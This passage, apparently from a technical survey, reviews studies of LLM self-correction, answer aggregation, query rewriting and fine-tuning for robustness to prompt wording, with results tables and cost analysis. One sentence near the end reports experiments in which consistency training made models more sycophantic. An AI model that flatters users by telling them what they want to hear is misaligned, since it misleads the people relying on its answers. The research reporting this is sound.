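yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

where M is the model. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback calls this slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the revised program uses. The software normally returns the last version. On tasks where quality goes up and down between rounds, it can return the version that the model scored highest.

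The original results for GPT-4, now an old model, varied greatly by task:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 required concepts in a text | Concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
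| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference figures are shares of head-to-head comparisons, so the 49-point gain in dialogue means the judge preferred the revised response about three times out of four. The researchers also compared some outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced them. For dialogue, they preferred the revised response 48% of the time and the first draft 20% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

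The content of the feedback mattered more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, the score was 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. On the task of making code faster, the three scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues read 35 code and mathematics cases in which feedback and revision had failed. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and gave the wrong location for the error in 33%. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%.

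In mathematics, ChatGPT rarely detected its own errors. Its feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although it had solved only 74.8% of them, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong drafts.

### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model revises its answers without outside feedback on whether they are right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

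| Model | GSM8K: draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | CommonSenseQA: draft | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model lost accuracy on both tests. In one failure, GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it wrongly reported a mistake in the calculation.

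That request assumes the answer contains a mistake, which probably made the losses larger. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. None of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on this model improved its accuracy.

Earlier studies reported large gains from revision because their software used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right draft. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing alone could produce much of that gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that was told its answer was wrong, then guessed among the remaining options for two rounds, would fix half of its errors and reach 87.9%.

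Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the required-concepts task from *Self-Refine*. The original first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include every concept, and the model learned this only from the feedback. In their replication with GPT-3.5, the loop raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1% with seven model calls. A first prompt that stated the requirement reached 81.8% with one call, and applying the loop to those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

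### Why revision can lower accuracy

A revision step can fix a wrong draft or spoil a right one, and a change in average accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then revises every draft, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 20% of the right ones:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
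| Right draft | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong draft | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, even though the model fixes a larger share of wrong drafts than it spoils of right ones. There are simply more right drafts to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the change as

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

where p₀ and p₁ are accuracy before and after revision, c is the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes and γ is the share of right drafts that it spoils. Revision helps only if c is greater than γp₀/(1 − p₀). At 70% accuracy and γ = 20%, the model would have to fix 47% of its wrong drafts to break even. At 95% accuracy it could not break even at all, because the required share exceeds 100%. With the rates in the table, a model that started at 50% would gain five points.

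Readers often can't work out from published averages what share of wrong drafts a model fixes and what share of right ones it spoils. In the GPT-4 experiment on GSM8K, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round of critique and revision. Reitich points out that the model could have fixed none of its nine wrong drafts and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen.

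If both rates stay constant, further rounds move accuracy towards c/(c + γ), which is 60% in the example. The model would go from 70% to 65%, then to 62.5%, and so on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a curve of this form,

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

where Acc₀ is the starting accuracy, Accₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, Upp is the limit and α sets the speed. With constant rates, α = 1 − c − γ. They call Upp an upper bound because they set out to explain improvement, but a model that starts above it loses accuracy.

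The same arithmetic is more encouraging for the worst wording of a question. Suppose one phrasing leads to the right answer 90% of the time and another only 30%. One round with the rates above would change these figures to 75% and 45%. The average would stay at 60%, but the worst wording would gain 15 points while the best lost 15. This assumes that revision works equally well under both phrasings, which is doubtful because the model rereads the same misleading question when it reviews its draft. Testing this assumption would require paraphrased questions and separate measurements of the two rates for each wording.

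### Self-correction in newer models

Recent results are better, especially on tasks where the model can check an answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without outside feedback. In the SAT task, the model must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by putting the values into the formula. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions on which revision fixed a wrong draft, followed by the percentage on which it made a right one wrong.

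| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (2.5 for HLE, 3 for the rest) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

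On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong. Gains were larger on BBEH tasks whose answers judge models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly less accurate after revision on the multiple-choice tasks.

Revision can raise average accuracy and still be risky for individual users. On HLE, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 11.0% to 13.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant. But it also made about 77% of the correct drafts wrong (8.5 of the original 11.0 points). Many of those correct drafts were probably lucky guesses that the model replaced with other guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and accuracy was so low.

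Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling or voting using the same number of model calls. Some of the gains might therefore come from the model attempting the problem again, without recognising its mistake.

Models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, also appear to benefit from repeated refinement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent improvement for such models, with diminishing returns over longer chains. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy generally levels off after one or two rounds. In its open-ended tasks, later revisions turned a growing number of right answers into wrong ones, which conflicts with the assumption of constant rates. In its multiple-choice tasks, models rarely changed their answers, whereas Stav and colleagues saw many changes. How readily a model changes its answer evidently depends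 on the model, the questions and the prompt.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error from locating it and fixing it. It proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The counts from Stav and colleagues give this mixed support. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of the five models on BBEH, and it fixed only 9% of its wrong drafts on the open-ended tasks, the lowest share. On the multiple-choice tasks it fixed 25%, the second-highest share.

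Huang and colleagues' finding that revision lowers accuracy therefore no longer holds for models in general. Revision can still lower accuracy where a model can't check its own answer, and where most first drafts are already right.

### Rewriting the question

In the query rewriting that Cao and colleagues tested, the model rewrites the user's prompt in a form that it expects to produce a better response, then answers the rewritten prompt. They describe no loop and no stopping rule. The model never reviews an answer, so it can't discover that its rewriting has changed the question. Their results for the three Llama-2 models on RobustAlpacaEval were poor:

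| Model | Average: before | After | Worst: before | After | Best: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 | 9.48 | 5.42 | 1.05 | 43.54 | 27.38 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 | 10.82 | 4.83 | 1.32 | 52.05 | 31.40 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 | 15.65 | 9.38 | 1.02 | 54.86 | 49.80 |

The average win-rate fell by 10.04, 13.15 and 13.53 points, and the worst win-rate fell to about 1 for all three models. Rewriting thus caused the largest relative losses for users who already had the worst results.

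One likely reason is that these models did little or no better than chance at telling the best wording of a request from the worst, and a model that can't recognise a better wording is unlikely to write one except by luck.

This explains why rewriting didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. If a model replaced one faithful paraphrase with another at random, its average win-rate would hardly change. The rewritten prompts must have been worse than the benchmark's human-checked paraphrases, perhaps because they dropped details or changed the request. The 70b model's best win-rate fell by only five points while its worst fell almost to zero, which suggests that some of its rewritten prompts were adequate and others were very bad. The experiment covers only models from 2023, and stronger models may rewrite more faithfully.

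### When to use critique, and what to log

Critique is most useful when evidence from outside the model shows which drafts need work. The evidence can come from unit tests for code, a calculator, a search engine or a separately trained checker. If the software revises only drafts that fail a reliable test, γ becomes zero. In the example of 100 questions, the model would still fix nine drafts but spoil none, and accuracy would rise to 79%.

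Even an imperfect checker can be enough. Suppose it flags 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, and revision has the same effect on flagged drafts as on others. The model would then fix 5.4 drafts and spoil 1.4 on average, for an accuracy of 74%.

The software should also rerun the tests after revision. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model. If the system had kept the old version whenever the new one failed, all 357 programs would still have passed.

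When the model has no outside evidence, critique is reasonable for requirements it can check by reading the draft, such as a word limit or a list of points to cover. The developer should first try stating these requirements in the original prompt, because that may make critique and revision unnecessary.

To see whether revision spoils right drafts, a developer has to keep every version of the answer, along with the feedback, any test results and the versions of the model and prompts. On a sample of questions with known answers, the developer marks the first draft and the revision by the same rule and fills in the four cells of the transition table. The sample must be fairly large. A result of fourteen spoiled drafts and nine fixed ones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40 in a sign test), and reaching p = 0.05 with the same proportions would take about 400 questions.

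Separate tables for different kinds of question are better than one overall table, since the mix of questions may change. Reitich predicted a model's accuracy after it had seen another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem. When the test problems all came from one difficulty level, predictions from overall rates were off by 7.1 points on average, while predictions from rates measured at each level were off by 3.8 points. A developer concerned with the worst case should also include several wordings of each question, to find out whether the spoiled drafts come mostly from particular wordings.

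Developers can measure how often the model changes a draft even on live traffic, where nobody knows the right answers. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high rate as a sign that the revision prompt needs adjusting. A rate near zero suggests the opposite problem, that the reviewer approves almost everything, as ChatGPT did in mathematics.

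## Aggregation compared with fine-tuning

A developer can fine-tune the model instead of combining or revising its answers, in the hope that a single answer will be good enough however the prompt is worded. Fu and Barez published the most direct comparison of the two approaches in March 2025 and concluded that Universal Self-Consistency (USC), mixture-of-agents and query rewriting had no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

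### The comparison by Fu and Barez

Fu and Barez used two small open models, Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b-v0.3. They first trained each model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on UltraFeedback, a dataset that has several scored answers to each request, and used only the highest-scoring answer. They made one pass through the data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

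They compared SFT with four other ways of training:

- Data augmentation adds machine-written paraphrases of 10,000 requests to the training data.
- Prompt consistency trains the model to answer a paraphrase the way it answered the original request.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activations during training and teaches it to produce the good answer anyway.
- Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP) is their own variant of LAT.

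The inference-time methods all ran on the SFT model. For USC, the model wrote four drafts with different random seeds and then picked one. For query rewriting, the model was told in a single prompt to paraphrase the request and answer the paraphrase. The mixture had two layers of four fine-tuned models each. All answers were sampled at temperature 1 from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

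The test was RobustAlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and GPT-4's answers as the reference.

| Method | Llama-3-8b, worst | Llama-3-8b, average | Mistral-7b, worst | Mistral-7b, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Data augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Prompt consistency | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |
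| USC | 1.01 | 15.22 | 1.85 | 12.25 |
| Query rewriting | 1.00 | 6.74 | 0.00 | 7.40 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 | 8.18 |

LAP had the highest average win-rate on both models, by 0.09 points on Llama and 1.43 on Mistral, but came third on worst win-rate on both. USC, an inference-time method, had the highest worst win-rate on Mistral.

### How Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing works

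Training a model on the worst wording of each request would require finding that wording, and nobody has a reliable way to do so. Fu and Barez looked for a clue in the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. They had Llama-2-13b-chat answer the RobustAlpacaEval requests, scored the answers with a reward model, and compared the hidden states of the wordings after the 20th of 40 layers. The further the worst paraphrase lay from the original request, the more the answer's quality tended to drop (rank correlation 0.36). They also report that the worst paraphrase lay further from the original than two paraphrases typically lie from each other. This is hard to interpret, because paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than any of them resembles a person's request. A better comparison would have used the distances from the original to all ten paraphrases.

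LAP therefore skips written paraphrases and moves the hidden states directly. For a request x with a good answer y, training goes as follows:

1. The software computes the ordinary loss J₀, which is low when the model finds y probable after x.
2. It adds a vector δ, the perturbation, to the hidden states after one chosen layer and computes the new loss J_δ.
3. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed while the software makes δ as large as it can without changing the loss by more than a small margin ε.
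4. In the outer loop, δ stays fixed while the software adjusts the weights θ to make y probable despite the perturbation.

The two objectives are

inner loop: maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

outer loop: minimise J_δ over θ

The limit on the loss stands in for the requirement that a paraphrase keep its meaning. To enforce it, the inner loop turns the limit into a penalty and minimises

−‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε)

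over δ, while it raises the multiplier λ whenever the perturbed loss exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. If J₀ is 1.20 and ε is 0.05, δ can grow until the loss reaches 1.25. On a random share of the examples the software skips both loops and does ordinary fine-tuning.

LAT looks for the perturbation of limited size that does the most damage, whereas LAP looks for the largest perturbation that does almost none, so LAP probably doesn't train on anything like a worst case. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is usual, a margin of 0.05 lets the perturbation lower the typical probability of each token in the good answer by only about 5%. A wording that ruins the answer would exceed that limit, so the inner loop would never produce an equivalent perturbation. LAP may still make the model less sensitive to phrasing in general.

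### Whether the results support the conclusion

All the worst win-rates in the table are very low, and several are close to whole numbers (0.00, 0.01, 1.00, 1.01), which would happen if the judge usually gave probabilities near 0 or 1. A question would then add a full point to the worst win-rate if all eleven answers won, and almost nothing if even one lost. USC's 1.85 on Mistral would mean that it did well on every wording of about two questions, and SFT's 0.01 would mean that it did so on none. That difference is too small to show that either method is better (p = 0.5 in a sign test). At the same rates, it would take about 300 questions to find a significant difference.

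LAP's results on Llama-3-8b suggest the same conclusion. Between the main comparison and the follow-up experiment, its worst win-rate rose without explanation from 1.99 to 4.98, and its average win-rate rose from 15.48 to 17.94. In the follow-up experiment, a variant described as using every example for both adversarial and ordinary training had a worst win-rate of 4.67. Taken literally, the published pseudocode would never run the adversarial step in this variant, which would make it the same as plain SFT, yet plain SFT scored 1.44 in the main comparison.

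If one method's score can differ by three points between two tables of the same paper, LAP's half-point lead over SFT on Llama means little, and so does USC's 0.43-point deficit. LAP's lead on Mistral is 1.58 points. Fu and Barez claim an improvement of up to four points, but the four-point figure comes from a rerun on a larger model with only 40 questions.

Average win-rates are more informative because all 1,100 answers contribute to them. USC and SFT are practically equal on this measure. Query rewriting lost 8.7 points on Llama and 5.2 on Mistral. Both losses are well above the unexplained 2.5-point shift in LAP's own average, and Cao and colleagues saw losses of the same kind. The mixture lost 3.2 and 4.4 points, which is weaker evidence of harm but consistent across both models. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Fu and Barez draw. Query rewriting clearly harmed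 these models, the mixture probably did, and USC made no measurable difference.

Some details of the setup also put the aggregation methods at a disadvantage. All the drafts answered the user's original wording, so a misleading phrasing could affect every one of them. Drafts written from several rewordings might have avoided this. The same small model wrote the drafts and combined them, which Fu and Barez suspect is a cause of the mixture's poor results. The prompts printed in the paper for USC and the mixture include the drafts but have no place for the user's request. The software may have supplied the request separately. If it didn't, the aggregator had to merge four answers without the question.

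Fu and Barez also did not apply aggregation to a model trained with LAP. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether USC adds anything after robustness training, even though the two approaches are compatible.

Fu and Barez gave the SFT version of Llama-3-8b a second round of training with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and does not specifically target paraphrases. The average win-rate rose from 15.39 to 24.61 and the worst from 1.44 to 4.83. When the same second round followed LAP, the scores were 31.53 and 5.12. General training to write better answers raised both scores more than most of the robustness methods did, although the gain in the worst score was again only about three points.

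### Training a model to answer every wording alike

Cao and colleagues tested a training method alongside voting and query rewriting. They call it swarm distillation, after earlier work. They took 10,000 requests, paraphrased them, and repeatedly drew two wordings of the same request at random. The model answered one wording, and they trained it to give that answer to the other without checking whether the answer was good.

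To decide when to stop, they measured how much the model's confidence in an answer depended on the wording before it. Let Sᵢⱼ be the average log-probability per token of answer j when the model reads wording i. Then

C = the mean over answers j of the standard deviation of Sᵢⱼ over wordings i

C is zero when an answer is equally probable under every wording. During training, C fell and then rose, and Cao and colleagues stopped training when it began to rise.

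| Model | Worst: before | After | Average: before | After | Standard deviation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 | 3.89 | 19.52 | 19.31 | 13.32 | 12.72 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 | 5.99 | 23.97 | 22.09 | 16.25 | 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 7.99 | 29.18 | 26.44 | 15.61 | 14.83 |

Scores varied less between wordings after training, but the average fell for all three models and the worst win-rate fell for two. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to its own outputs, which may be poorer than the data it originally learned from. The choice of target probably matters too, because a randomly chosen answer is on average no better than the one it replaces. Training on such answers can therefore make the model's answers more similar without improving them. The prompt-consistency baseline of Fu and Barez works on the same principle, and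 it also lowered the average for both of their models.

More recently, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, instead fine-tuned four base models on known correct answers from 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task absent from the training. Each dataset came with several templates, which are fixed ways of turning an example into a prompt. One template for a cause-and-effect question might end in "What's the best option?" and another might ask for the most plausible cause. The study's only inference-time baseline is in-context learning, where the prompt to a model without this fine-tuning includes four solved examples, so it does not test voting or synthesis.

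The scores below measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. "Several templates" means that each training batch uses a single template, but the template changes from batch to batch.

| Model | In-context, average | In-context, worst | One template, average | One template, worst | Several templates, average | Several templates, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.514 | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.449 |
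| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.192 | 0.056 | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.534 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.660 | 0.469 | 0.634 | 0.416 | 0.653 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.645 | 0.493 |

On the two small models, training on several templates raised the worst-template score by about 0.15, a much clearer gain than any in the comparison by Fu and Barez. On the 8-billion-parameter models, the score rose by 0.046 for one and fell by 0.026 for the other. For Qwen3-8B, putting solved examples in the prompt did slightly better than this training schedule on both measures, though other schedules reached a worst-template score of up to 0.485. Sadrieh and Štefánik point out that the solved examples came from the test datasets and included correct answers, which favours the in-context method.

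These worst scores are a less severe measure than a worst win-rate, because Sadrieh and Štefánik took the minimum over whole-dataset averages, as *Brittlebench* did. But the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance after every kind of training.

Two more elaborate methods, PPCL and CoIN, mostly matched or fell behind simple training on varied templates. PPCL adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities differ between two templates, and CoIN trains the model to represent prompts with the same meaning similarly. PPCL's penalty reduced the differences on familiar tasks but not on new ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence between outputs under different templates on held-back examples from the training datasets was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.109 with single-template training. On unseen tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.070 with single-template training.

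The order of the training data mattered because different templates can move the same parameter in opposite directions. When a batch contained all the templates for an example, this happened for 57% to 64% of the parameters. Averaging such updates partly cancels them out. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore recommend trying one template per batch or simple shuffling before anything more complicated.

*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) shows that training on a single phrasing is not enough even when a model has only one task, in this case labeling the columns of data tables. Fine-tuning with one template improved performance on prompts in that template, but the models remained sensitive to other phrasings. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned and in-context methods for handling formatting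 changes on eight models and 52 tasks.

### Training on combined answers

A developer can also use aggregation to produce training data. The system generates several drafts for each training question and combines them, and the developer fine-tunes the model to give the combined answer in one attempt. The fine-tuned model then generates only one answer per user question, and combining is needed only when the training data is made.

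*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines a quantity that shows what such training changes. For a question x, let

S(x) = the largest value of P(a | x) over all answers a

S(x) is the probability of the model's most common answer. The share of sampled drafts that agree with the majority estimates it. A vote over many drafts returns the most common answer almost every time. Training on the winning answers raises S(x), so a single draft becomes more likely to give the answer a vote would choose.

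*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports that, after being trained to give consistent answers across languages, Qwen2.5 models came close to their peak voting accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test with fewer drafts.

Fine-tuning a model on its own majority votes also preserves the errors of those votes. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its probability of being correct is 0.6 on 70% of them and 0.3 on the other 30%. A single answer is right 51% of the time, and a vote over very many answers is right 70% of the time. A model trained perfectly on the votes would also reach 70%, with only one answer per question. But on the harder questions, its chance of being right would fall from 30% to zero, and later voting could not restore it because every answer to a given question would be the same wrong one.

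Pooling drafts from several wordings before choosing the training answer is therefore important for robustness to wording. If the vote were held separately for each wording, a misleading wording would produce a wrong training answer, and training would make that error permanent. With a pooled vote, the model would instead be trained to respond to the misleading wording with the answer that won across all the wordings. Swarm distillation doesn't pool answers this way, and instead uses the answer from whichever wording the software draws.

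Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat these methods as special cases of one objective. It adds a score for agreement between related inputs to the usual training objective:

maximise L(θ) + μ · (average agreement between answers to related inputs)

Here L(θ) rewards correct or preferred answers, and μ sets the weight of agreement. The first term is there to prevent trivial solutions, such as a model that agrees with itself perfectly because it gives the same empty reply to every question. The paper also cites experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

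### The break-even point

Fine-tuning costs a fixed amount F. If one query costs c_a with aggregation and c_f with the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = F / (c_a − c_f)

queries. For a rough idea of F, Sadrieh and Štefánik used about 2,800 hours on Nvidia H200 graphics processors for their whole study, which included some thirty full training runs and the search for good settings. At an assumed $3.50 an hour this comes to $9,800.

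The table assumes that F is $10,000, that a million tokens cost $0.25 to read and $1 to write, and that a question has 100 tokens and an answer has 500. It leaves out the short fixed instructions in the prompts. Answering a million queries once each then costs $525 with either the ordinary model or the fine-tuned one.

| Method | Cost per million queries | Break-even, in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | $625 | 100 million |
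| USC, four drafts | $2,635 | 4.7 million |
| Mixture, four proposers and one aggregator | $3,125 | 3.8 million |
| Mixture, two full layers of four | $6,200 | 1.8 million |
| Vote over sixteen drafts | $8,400 | 1.3 million |

An internal tool with a thousand queries a day would take about thirteen years to reach the break-even point for USC, while a consumer product with a million queries a day would reach it within a week. Training also has to pay for itself before the developer replaces the backbone. If the developer replaces it every six months, USC is cheaper below about 26,000 queries a day.

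A fine-tuned model may need dedicated hardware. If this doubled the cost of an ordinary answer, the break-even point for USC would rise to 6.3 million queries. Voting with fewer drafts also raises the break-even point. In a worked example by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 drafts to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote, but fewer than 10 if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones. At the prices above, going from 40 drafts to 10 would raise the break-even point from about 490,000 queries to 2.1 million, not counting the cost of the ratings.

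A system can also vote only when it seems necessary. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two very small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The software generated one greedy answer and used signals from that pass to decide whether to sample more. It skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and saved 36% to 79% of the computation. If a sixteen-draft vote could save as much, its break-even point would be between 2.1 and 8.1 million queries. Skipping votes can also prevent errors, because voting turned a correct greedy answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts.

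GPU time may be a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. F. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how Thomson Reuters continued the training of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, for legal, tax and journalistic work. They put the final training run at under $450,000 and the total development cost at about $40 million, including staff, experts and reusable infrastructure. This is an extreme case, since they updated all the weights of a very large model, but a developer who counts only the final run could underestimate the break-even point many times over.

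The formula also assumes that both options give equally good answers. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Fu and Barez's results don't show that either USC or LAP improves the worst answer. Where neither does, plain SFT with one answer per question is the option that takes the least compute.

### Latency, access and new tasks

A fine-tuned model can show its answer as it writes. With USC, the drafts can run in parallel, but the user sees nothing until the slowest draft is complete and the model has chosen one. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token draft takes ten seconds, and a two-layer mixture has the same wait before its final answer begins. This delay is the same at any query volume, so a voice assistant may need fine-tuning even where aggregation would be cheaper.

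Aggregation works with any model that a developer can send prompts to, including commercial models from several companies at once. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a provider that offers training as a service. LAP also reads and alters hidden states during training, which in practice limits it to open models. When a better backbone appears, an aggregation system can switch to it after testing, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated on the new model.

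Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that it wasn't meant to change. Fu and Barez tested their trained models on six standard benchmarks. LAP seems to have done no harm, averaging 60.43 with Llama-3-8b against 59.86 for SFT, and 58.36 with Mistral against 58.72. LAT, however, lowered Llama's score on ARC's easier science questions from 80.30 to 62.84. The *Thomson* model's overall score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and its score in a safety category labelled robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3, although the report says that its method almost completely eliminates forgetting.

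Aggregation can't cause this kind of lasting damage, and a developer can switch it off for any task where it does badly. It can still worsen answers to a new kind of question, as it did for many questions in earlier experiments with voting and synthesis. With either method, the developer needs test questions from the new task in several wordings. For a fine-tuned model, those wordings should differ from the ones used in training, since PPCL looked successful on familiar tasks but failed on new ones.

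## Why the aggregator's ability limits the worst case

In Fu and Barez's comparison, mixture-of-agents and query rewriting had the lowest worst win-rates. Fu and Barez suggest that this is "possibly because they both rely on external capable LLM" to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the drafts. But the set-up they describe used only the small fine-tuned models, with no external model. The two methods probably scored poorly because they need a capable model and didn't have one.

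The idea that the aggregator's ability limits the worst case is a conjecture. Fu and Barez did not test it, which would have required giving the same drafts to a stronger aggregator. When they repeated the comparison on a larger model, both the proposers and the aggregator changed. The explanation also fits query rewriting poorly, since that method produces one answer and has nothing to aggregate. It is plausible for mixture-of-agents, because a weak aggregator can do the most damage on the wordings that already produce the worst drafts.

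### How a weak aggregator widens the gap

A system that combines drafts can succeed by keeping a right draft or by recovering from wrong ones. For a given wording of a question, let a be the probability that at least one draft is right, k the probability that the final answer is right when there is such a draft, and r the probability that it is right when there is none. Then

P(success) = a·k + (1 − a)·r

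Suppose the aggregator never recovers, so r = 0. The proposers produce at least one right draft with probability 0.9 on a good wording and 0.5 on a bad one. The aggregator receives the same wording, and the bad one also makes it less accurate, so it keeps a right draft with probability 0.9 on the good wording and 0.5 on the bad one.

| | Good wording | Bad wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right draft | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
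| After a weak aggregator (keeps 0.9 and 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| After a strong aggregator (keeps 0.95 on both) | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Strong aggregator answering alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

If each set contains four independent drafts, a single draft is right 44% of the time on the good wording and 16% on the bad one. Even the weak aggregator improves on a single answer for both users, but it adds 37 points for the user with the good wording and only 9 for the other, so the gap between them doubles from 28 points to 56. This would look like a clear success in an evaluation that reports only the average.

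Even an aggregator that the wording doesn't confuse would keep fewer right drafts on the bad wording, because wrong drafts outnumber them more often. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment with contest mathematics, a small model returned the right answer 67.2% of the time when only one of four drafts was right and 88.7% when two or more were. In the four-draft example, these rates give k = 0.81 on the good wording and 0.72 on the bad one.

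The strong aggregator nearly doubles the score on the bad wording, but half of the time none of the drafts is right, so without recovery even a perfect aggregator could not exceed 0.50. If the strong aggregator could answer the question alone with probability 0.8, it would do much better on this wording by ignoring the drafts. To match 0.8 while reading them, it would have to recover from 65% of the sets with no right draft, whereas Farmanfarmaian's model recovered from 15.5%.

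A deployed system can't distinguish which wording it has received. If it has to treat both the same way, letting the strong aggregator answer alone scores 0.80 on either wording, while aggregation averages about 0.67 and scores 0.48 in the worst case. On the good wording, the aggregator alone scores less than six points below aggregation.

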